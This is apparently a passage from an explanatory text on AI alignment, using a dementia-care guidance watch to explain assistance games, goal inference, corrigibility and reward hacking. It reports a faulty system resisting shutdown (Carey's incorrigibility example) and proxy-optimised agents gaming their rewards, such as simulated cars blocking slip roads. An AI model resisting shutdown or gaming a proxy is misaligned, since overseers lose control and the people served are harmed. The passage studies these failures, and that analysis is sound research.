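In general, each player's best strategy depends on the other's. The problem becomes simpler if designers fix a behaviour model $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ takes action $a^H$ in state $s$. Finding the system's best response to that model is then a POMDP, the kind of problem that COACH's designers had to solve. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. The conversion goes as follows:

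1. Make the goal part of the state, which becomes the pair $(s, \theta)$. The system sees $s$ but not $\theta$, and $\theta$ never changes.
2. Treat the person's actions as part of how the world works. The probability of reaching $s'$ after the system's action $a^R$ is $\sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$.
3. Average the reward over the person's possible actions in the same way.
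4. Treat the action that the person actually takes as an observation, and use it to update the belief $b$ about the goal by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}.$$

The transition probabilities drop out of the last formula because the goal affects the next state only through the person's action, which the system observes.

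Suppose Mr. Alois leaves his room without an appointment. The watch assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to his wanting the dining room and 0.4 to his wanting the garden. At every junction, left leads towards the garden and right towards the dining room. According to the behaviour model, he turns towards his goal 80% of the time, independently at each junction.

He turns left. The garden gets $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and the dining room $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, so the probability of the garden rises to $0.32/0.44$, or about 0.73. Suppose also that a hint towards the right place saves him five minutes and a hint towards the wrong one costs him ten:

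| Left turns so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the garden | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Expected minutes saved by a garden hint | −4.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

If the watch can ask him where he is going, he always answers correctly, and being asked is as bad as losing one minute, then asking is worth $5 - 1 = 4$ minutes. Leaving aside the option of waiting, the watch should ask after one or two left turns but give the hint without asking after three. If he named the wrong place one time in five, asking after the first turn would be worth only about 1.4 minutes, still more than the 0.9 from an immediate hint.

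### Where the value model has gone

The designers of the watch in this example gave it a value model with several parts, even though it starts with no information about where Mr. Alois wants to go.

One part is the set of possible goals. If Mr. Alois is looking for a friend who used to live in another wing, his goal is not on the list. After three left turns, the watch will still assign a 98% probability to the garden. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever he does.

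The prior matters even for goals on the list. If the prior for the dining room were 0.99, the probability of the garden would be only about 0.39 after three left turns, and the watch might keep directing him to the dining room.

The behaviour model has the largest effect, because it determines what Mr. Alois's actions are evidence for. Suppose he confuses the corridor with the one in his old house and turns away from his goal 80% of the time. The same left turn as before then supports the opposite conclusion, raising the probability of the dining room from 0.6 to 0.86.

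There is also the shared reward, which in the example counts minutes. The watch can learn where Mr. Alois wants to go, but it cannot learn that he would rather be lost for a while than have a device direct him. Designers could add a goal parameter for this, but only if they had thought of it. (Inverse reward design, a related method, takes an objective that designers have already written as its evidence about what they want.)

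An assistance game thus changes the first premise of the optimisation claim. The designers must include the correct value model for each resident among those they allow for, and they need an accurate account of how each resident's values lead to actions. Nobody needs to know in advance which model is correct for a particular resident, which helps in a home where residents disagree about calls to nurses.

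*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that there may be no correct model to find. It distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has one at all. The daughter who could not rank two of her father's afternoons, for example, may not have one. If her judgements are right, no $\theta$ that stands for a single scoring function represents them, yet a system that assigns probabilities only to such functions will still become more confident in one of them as evidence comes in.

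### When the person teaches

A fixed behaviour model does not allow for the person adapting to the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot watches her make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

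Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she only wanted the best two items for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot, expecting this, would conclude that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, a loss of 0.02, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

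The same reasoning gives the exact values of $\theta$ at which she should change what she makes. Making one of each brings $1 + 50 = 51$ in total, and making two staples brings $92(1 - \theta)$. One of each is better when $\theta$ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). A robot that assumes her behaviour simply displays her preferences therefore gives her a reason to behave differently.

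Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested ways of teaching a robot in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator who went to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little about the rest of the map. When the demonstrator also visited other good spots, the robot estimated the reward function more accurately and lost less reward when it later acted alone.

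They also proved that the best *pair* of strategies solves a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. This makes the problem much easier than most games with private information, though still hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the goal, which makes an exact solution practical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn nearly optimal strategies over repeated interactions.

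All this assumes that the person can teach the robot. The optimal pair of strategies also requires the person and the robot to agree on them before the person learns the goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. A resident with advanced dementia may not know that the watch uses his turns to infer his goal, let alone choose his turns to inform it. For him, a fixed behaviour model is the more realistic assumption, provided it describes him well.

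### AssistanceZero and a house with 10^400 possible designs

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the approach works with far more. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. An assistant moves around the same grid and can place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan, which is one of about $10^{400}$ possibilities. The reward is 1 for an action that brings the structure one block closer to the plan and −1 for an action that takes it one block further away.

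The researchers first fixed a behaviour model and trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of learning by trial and error. This failed, as the simulated person took about as many placing and breaking actions with the assistant (203) as alone (200). The reason was probably that the reward was very noisy. It depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan often turned out wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks usually lowered the reward, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

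Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with a bonus for correct ones, raised the share of the house it built to about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires knowing the next position and the reward, and in an assistance game both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. A neural network fills the gaps. From the history of play, it produces four outputs:

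- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the plan;
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The third output makes the huge number of plans manageable, because the network predicts about 1,100 positions instead of listing $10^{400}$ houses. The search simulates many continuations of the game. In each, it picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried, draws the person's action from the fourth output, and works out the new state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans:

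$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ the history with the new actions added. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the second output as an estimate of everything that follows, and updates its ratings of the actions that led there. During training, the network learns to imitate the choices that the search arrives at, and to predict the plans and actions that actually occurred.

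With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

### Eight behaviour models

An assistant that suits a simulated person may not suit a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight behaviour models with real players. Two chose actions to maximise reward, one trained with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses, in 18 sessions altogether, with or without a human helper. Another three, using a method called piKL, combined imitation with a search for actions that earn reward. The table gives each kind's prediction error for people building alone, where lower is better, and how much of a house it built alone in ten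 minutes:

| Behaviour model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, three versions | 1.89–2.13 | 30–41% |
| Imitation with search, three versions | 1.98–2.25 | 66–75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built too fast and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real players. Imitation with search (piKL) came close on both measures. The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. Assistants trained with reward-maximising partners did worst, and those trained with piKL partners did best. The assumption that people act nearly optimally, common in theoretical work, was therefore the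 least useful here.

When the best piKL model simulated the person, AssistanceZero cut the person's actions from 245 to 179 (27%), and about as much of the house got built. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, first on simulated building sessions and then on recordings of a human helper, but it saved only about four actions.

### The study with real players

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it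 responded to corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break similar ones.

This is good evidence that a system can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour and be useful while it does so. However, every participant was shown an exact plan as a transparent blueprint. The goal was set before the game began, did not change, and was the kind of house the assistant had trained on. The reward formula was also beyond dispute, since the task was to match the blueprint. In a nursing home, those are the hardest conditions to meet. Training also requires the true plan for every simulated game, so that the network can learn to predict it. A watch trained in the same way would need simulated residents whose values somebody had already specified.

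### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots this way, with messages replacing building actions. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another, given the task, would judge the result. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions. They also expect it to produce less deception than the usual training on human ratings, because an assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would still get a low score from the judge.

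The original definition doesn't fit conversation well, since people often work out what they want while they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals that can change. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later rule out dairy. A language model generates goals in words, compares them in pairs for plausibility, and drops those that no longer fit. A watch using this method could consider goals its designers had not listed, such as finding an old friend, as long as the language model generated them. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method finds the best strategy or settles on the right goals.

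*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method designed for language models and the closest counterpart to the watch's choice between asking and giving a hint. REVOIR generates several interpretations of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the answers the user might give, updates the weights, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

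In a simulated kitchen, the assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that the benchmark's designers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because an attempt followed by a correction was often as informative as a clarifying question. Other language models that reasoned at length before replying asked very few clarifying questions, and tended to use any further reasoning to compose the answer.

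The users in these experiments were also language models, with the hidden preferences written into their instructions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by giving the assistant a different user model from the one that played the user. They describe testing with real users as an important next step. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people.

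Another option is to avoid inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the parts that are easy to predict, so that the person soon reaches a real choice. This method doesn't need a list of possible goals or a prior over them, but it still needs a model of what people are likely to write. It also relies on the value judgement that having more choices is good for people, which could be wrong for a resident who finds choices confusing.

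### Behaviour alone does not identify goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system cannot learn both a person's goals and the behaviour model from the same observations without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$.

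For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is enough to prove this. Mr. Alois could therefore be turning left because he wants the garden and knows the way, because he wants the dining room and reliably goes the wrong way, or because he has no preference and happens to turn left. Watching him longer would not show which explanation is right, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything he will do.

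Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, can lead the system to absurd conclusions about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner (how the person chooses actions) and the reward (what he wants). Once a program contains the person's behaviour, it takes only a few more instructions to add "and he wants nothing" or "and he wants to do exactly what he does". A sensible explanation needs more instructions because it has to separate his wishes from his errors. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation barely changes its length, but gives one in which he wants the opposite of what everyone thinks and always fails to get it. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the sensible explanation the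 shortest code, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

In the worst case, a system that relies on the wrong explanation loses at least half as much as the worst possible strategy would.

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share *normative assumptions*, which are judgements, not obtainable from any observation, about what counts as a reason or an error. Designers can build such assumptions into a behaviour model. For instance, they might assume that a resident who answers a question calmly means what he says. His answer is also behaviour, so without some such assumption the designers could infer nothing about his goal from it.

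With dementia, people often disagree about these assumptions. When a resident heads for the front door every evening, a nurse may say that the resident wants to go out, while his son, who has seen the same walks, says that he is confused and wants to feel safe. A designer who writes "disoriented residents head for exits by mistake" into the behaviour model has sided with the son, and the watch will then treat every walk to the door as further evidence of confusion.

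### How much a wrong behaviour model matters

Even with sensible assumptions, no behaviour model will be exactly right. In the garden example, suppose that Mr. Alois turns towards his goal 60% of the time instead of 80%. After three left turns, the true probability that he is heading for the garden is 0.69, not 0.98. A hint towards the garden is then worth 0.4 minutes instead of the 4.7 that the watch calculates, so the watch should have asked.

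Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how large such errors can become. They infer the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

The first result is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, then for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, this constructed person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to be true of a real person.

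Their second result rules out such cases with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter increases must not become more likely again as the parameter increases further. If both the model and the person satisfy it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $D$ the average divergence in the situations that the person meets, and $c$ a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the behaviour model then halves the bound on the squared error in the goal.

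Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated tasks where the demonstrator was short-sighted or misjudged how the world works. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred landing place became more accurate as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

This is a reason to invest in better behaviour models, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct behaviour model would single out one true reward. Their bound also applies to error in the reward parameters, not to the harm from acting on them, and they point out that in some environments a small error in the parameters causes a large loss. They also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. It might also fail for a resident who takes the short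 route to a pleasant place but, because he panics, a roundabout one to a place he is desperate to reach.

### When the system has a reason to defer

Inferring goals could also make a system safer, because one that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person stop it. After Mr. Alois's first left turn, a hint towards the garden saves an average of 0.9 minutes, because it has a 73% chance of saving five minutes and a 27% chance of losing ten. If he can veto the hint and always does so when it is wrong, the average saving rises to 3.6 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued formally in 2017 that a system uncertain about the goal gains by obeying an instruction to shut down, as long as the instruction carries information about what the person wants.

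Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the incentive disappears when the system has the wrong model, which is when people most need it. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system calculates 54 where it should have calculated −50. The faulty system then rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the person wants, so no instruction can change its choice. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected result is

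$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

Adding a shutdown command worth 0 makes no difference, because the faulty system expects at least 2 from continuing.

Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose the watch has a stop button, which residents who don't want guidance press 95% of the time and residents who do want it press by mistake 5% of the time. If the prior probability that Mr. Alois wants guidance is 0.5, one press reduces it to 0.05. If the prior is 0.999, one press reduces it only to 0.98, and he has to press three times before it falls below a half. If the prior is 1, no number of presses will change it. A wrong behaviour model can also cause the problem. If designers assume that disoriented residents press buttons at random, the system will not treat their presses as evidence of what they want, so the residents who most need a way to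 refuse guidance won't have one.

One reply is that a system should sometimes ignore instructions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued in 2017, or a bug, as Carey thinks. Milli and colleagues proved that departing from a person's instructions does no harm on average if the system's beliefs about the goal are correct. For example, a watch might keep guiding a resident who had pressed the button by accident. Carey accepts the theorem but denies that designers can count on those beliefs being correct, and he points out that a shutdown button is there for when everything else has failed.

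Another reply is to give the system a broader prior, so that it never becomes so sure of a person's goals that it stops responding to their corrections. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty makes a system perform worse, so designers have to strike a balance. A watch that always assigned a substantial probability to Mr. Alois wanting no help would rarely give any. Carey adds that this approach is safe only if the system is uncertain about everything that could matter, which would require far too much computation.

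Milli and colleagues also suggested a test in which the system follows instructions for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. The test could reveal that a resident presses the stop button far more often than the prior implies. In Carey's view, such a test protects only against the kinds of error it can detect.

He prefers to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, so that it depends on one small, well-tested piece of software instead of the whole value model. In his example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an expected result of 0.9. This still fails if the faulty system can reach its goal in a way that leaves nobody able to shut it down, because it then expects to gain by doing so. A watch has few ways to do this, so a button that cuts off its hints would be easy to build. The home would still have to decide whether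 the button also cancels a call to a nurse, and inferring Mr. Alois's goals cannot settle that if he presses it while lost at night.

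## What the optimum is worth when the value model is wrong

A value model will probably contain mistakes, whether designers write it or a system infers it from behaviour. The loss these mistakes cause is easiest to study with a perfect simulation, which correctly predicts the events each strategy leads to, so only the scores can be wrong. This loss, called *regret*, is the difference in true value between the truly best strategy and the one the optimiser chose.

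### A bound on regret

Write $V(\pi)$ for the true expected value of a strategy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for the score that the value model gives it. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best strategy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest score. Suppose the model misjudges no strategy by more than $\varepsilon$, so that $|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $\pi$. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$
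$$\le \hat V(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon$$
$$\le V(\hat\pi) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and third lines use the premise, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. If no score on a 100-point scale is off by more than 3 points, the chosen strategy is at most 6 points worse than the best. No smaller bound holds in general. If one strategy is truly $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, but its score is $\varepsilon$ too high and the best strategy's score is $\varepsilon$ too low, the two scores tie. The optimiser may then pick the worse strategy.

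The proof also works with a weaker premise, that the model neither underrates the best strategy nor overrates the chosen one by more than $\varepsilon$. Underrating a mediocre strategy does no harm, because it shouldn't be chosen anyway. Overrating a strategy is more dangerous, because the optimiser may then choose it. Designers don't know in advance which strategy the optimiser will choose, so they need a bound on overrating for every strategy it could choose, including those nobody has examined.

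If the watch had only six settings, stakeholders could look at simulated afternoons under each one. A watch that distinguishes ten areas and counts failed hints has $2^{60}$ possible strategies, and people can look at only a tiny fraction of them. The highest-scoring strategy is also not typical of the rest, because a search for the highest score tends to find strategies that the model overrates. Fresh simulation runs would show whether a strategy won by luck, but not whether the formula is wrong, because they would use the same formula.

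The size of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what the system can do. The autonomy formula that gives full marks to a resident locked in his room may be accurate to within a few points for every setting of the watch, because the watch can't lock doors. If a later version controlled the doors, the same formula would be wrong by almost 100 points for one of its strategies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a similar objection to research that assumes a fixed limit on the error in every state. They found that in many realistic cases the error in some states can be arbitrarily large.

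### Wrong weights in the hint example

In the constructed example of one-minute hints and five-minute escorts, the best setting is five hints if $w$, the weight of a lost minute, is below 1, and no hints if $w$ is above 1.

Suppose the designers use $w = 0.9$ when the true weight is 1.1. The optimiser chooses five hints instead of none, which looks like a serious mistake. But at the true weight, five hints cost 5.34 nurse-minutes per episode and calling at once costs 5, so the regret is only 0.34. If the true weight is 2, five hints cost 8.36 and the regret is 3.36. For any true weight above 1, the regret from choosing five hints is

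$$C(5) - C(0) = 5(w - 1)(1 - 0.8^5) \approx 3.36\,(w - 1).$$

The loss from using a wrong weight depends on how far the true weight lies beyond the break-even point, not on how far it lies from the designers' weight. Designers who used 0.1 when the truth was 0.9 would lose nothing, even though their weight was a ninth of the true one, because both weights lead to the same choice. An error near the break-even point can easily change the choice but causes little loss, because the settings are almost equally good there.

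The $2\varepsilon$ bound is loose here. With weights of 0.9 and 1.1, the model gives the exact cost of calling at once but underestimates the cost of five hints by 0.67, so the bound is 1.34, four times the actual regret.

With $w = 0$, the objective counts only the nurse's time and ignores lost time. Each further hint then looks like an improvement, so the watch calls the nurse as late as its settings allow. The limit of five hints keeps the regret from growing, and makes both the choice and the regret the same as with $w = 0.9$.

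Suppose the limit is now 100 hints, and in one episode in ten the resident cannot follow hints and the watch cannot detect this. Extra hints still save a little of the nurse's time in the other nine, so an optimiser with $w = 0$ uses all 100. If the true weight is 2, the average cost per episode is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (200 + 5) = 29.5$, compared with 5 for calling at once. Under the old limit of five hints, the average would have been about 9, so the same omission does far more harm when the optimiser can give more hints.

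### Objectives that omit something people value

Omissions from a value model are hard to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both must put their goals into terms that someone or something else can act on, and lose part of those goals in the process. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a public transport model, which may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

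Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about objectives of this kind. They use the word *proxy* for the measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people actually value. Their assumptions are:

- People care about $L$ attributes of the world. Their utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute makes room to raise another.
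- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The system keeps pushing it towards its highest possible value.
- For any level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, if one changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

By the theorem, for any level $u$, however low, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy of the kind described and every method of optimising it.

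The proof starts from the states that people would still accept, those with utility of at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score in this set. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. An optimiser that keeps going will eventually pass the highest acceptable score, and from then on every state it reaches has utility below $u$.

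In the nursing home, the omitted attribute might be the time residents spend with somebody beside them, and the freed resource might be the nurses' time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. When the system optimised a proxy made of only the first two, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included. A successful first few months would therefore be weak evidence that an incomplete objective is safe.

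How far the result applies to a real device depends on each assumption. If nurses walk round the home every half hour whatever the watch does, no resident can be alone for longer than that. The optimiser may still push the wait to half an hour, but the theorem no longer predicts unlimited harm. Some attributes also use no resources. A friendly recorded voice takes no longer to play than an unfriendly one, so an optimiser whose objective ignored the voice would gain nothing by making it worse.

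The compactness assumption can fail when attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the limit on resources is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. A system that maximises $s_1$ alone lowers $s_2$ without limit, but $s_1$ can rise by the same amount, so utility can stay at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the assumption holds if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes and that the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Such diminishing returns are plausible in a nursing home, where a nurse's first free hour is probably worth more than her fifth.

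The theorem describes where an optimiser ends up if it can keep changing the world and nobody revises its objective, but not how long that takes. A watch with six settings runs out of options long before that point. The loss is also avoidable, in the model at least, if people update the proxy often enough or the system leaves the attributes the proxy omits unchanged.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

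An incomplete proxy can go up and down with what people value in past records and still be a bad target for optimisation. Suppose a home's records show that on quiet days nurses have seven free hours and residents spend 5 minutes lost and alone, while on difficult days nurses have five free hours and residents spend 40 minutes lost and alone. Nurses' free time then looks like an excellent measure of safety. But a watch that never called anyone might give the nurses eight free hours and leave residents lost and alone for two hours.

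The records were accurate. Free time and safety went together because both depended on how often residents got disoriented. The watch cannot change that, so it can raise free time only by withholding calls, which lowers safety. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Laidlaw and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing strategies with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. It is *hackable* if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. Skalse and colleagues had earlier set a much stricter standard for calling a reward function unhackable. They found that, trivial cases aside, only the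 true reward itself, possibly rescaled, could meet it.

Laidlaw and colleagues then optimised proxies in five simulated environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, on each environment's own scale, where higher is better:

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
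| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Answers from a language model | Comes from a smaller, less reliable judge | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | Also rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising each one produced a worse result than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. This raised the average speed because cars already on the motorway could move freely, but the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so their behaviour could not have revealed the fault in the proxy.

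Three of the environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, and the tomato-watering robot came from a collection of safety tests, so the table can't show how common the problem is. It does show that losses can be far larger than the possible gains. In the traffic simulation, optimising the true reward would have gained 1,350 points over the base policy, whereas optimising the proxy lost 55,100.

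Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Let $\Delta V$ be a strategy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\Delta \tilde V$ its gain in proxy reward, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde V}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

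$\chi^2$ measures how much the strategy favours situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and a new strategy spends 10% of its time in a situation that takes up 0.1% of the time under ordinary care, without otherwise changing the mix of situations. Then $\chi^2$ is about 9.8, and the proxy has to improve by about 1.4 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any real improvement. If the situation never occurs under ordinary care, the theorem doesn't apply, and the correlation doesn't guarantee any real improvement, however much the proxy improves.

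### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Correlation breaks down in this way even when no unusual option, such as a blocked slip road, is available. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimising a proxy means moving through this solid in the direction that increases the proxy fastest.

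An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A watch can save nurses' time by giving clearer hints, which saves $x$ minutes a day, or by waiting longer before it calls them, which saves $y$ minutes. The proxy is the total time saved, $x + y$. The true value is $2x - y$, because clear hints also spare residents distress and long waits do more harm than the nurses' time is worth. Clearer hints can save at most 4 minutes and longer waits at most 10.

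Starting from zero, the proxy rises fastest if $x$ and $y$ grow together. By the time both reach 4, the true value has risen from 0 to 4. Clearer hints can't save anything more after that, so the only way to raise the proxy further is to wait longer. As $y$ goes from 4 to 10, the proxy rises from 8 to 14 and the true value falls from 4 to −2. The proxy's definition has not changed and the optimiser has made no error, but no remaining change raises both the proxy and the true value.

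Karwowski and colleagues show that this is the general mechanism. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and the search starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. When the search hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward. The search turns again at each further face, with the same possible result. The risk is smaller when the original angle is smaller.

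"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy for it is optimised more strongly. The tests used four kinds of small artificial environment, including grids and randomly generated decision problems. Pairs of reward functions were drawn at random and blended to give proxies at different distances from the true reward, and the strength of optimisation was increased step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

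This figure is not an estimate for nursing homes, because random rewards are unlikely to resemble formulas that people have designed and checked. It also counts drops of any size. However, the remaining 80.7% are not all successes. The true reward can rise without a drop and still stop well short of the best achievable value, so the regret may be large.

### A small average error is not enough

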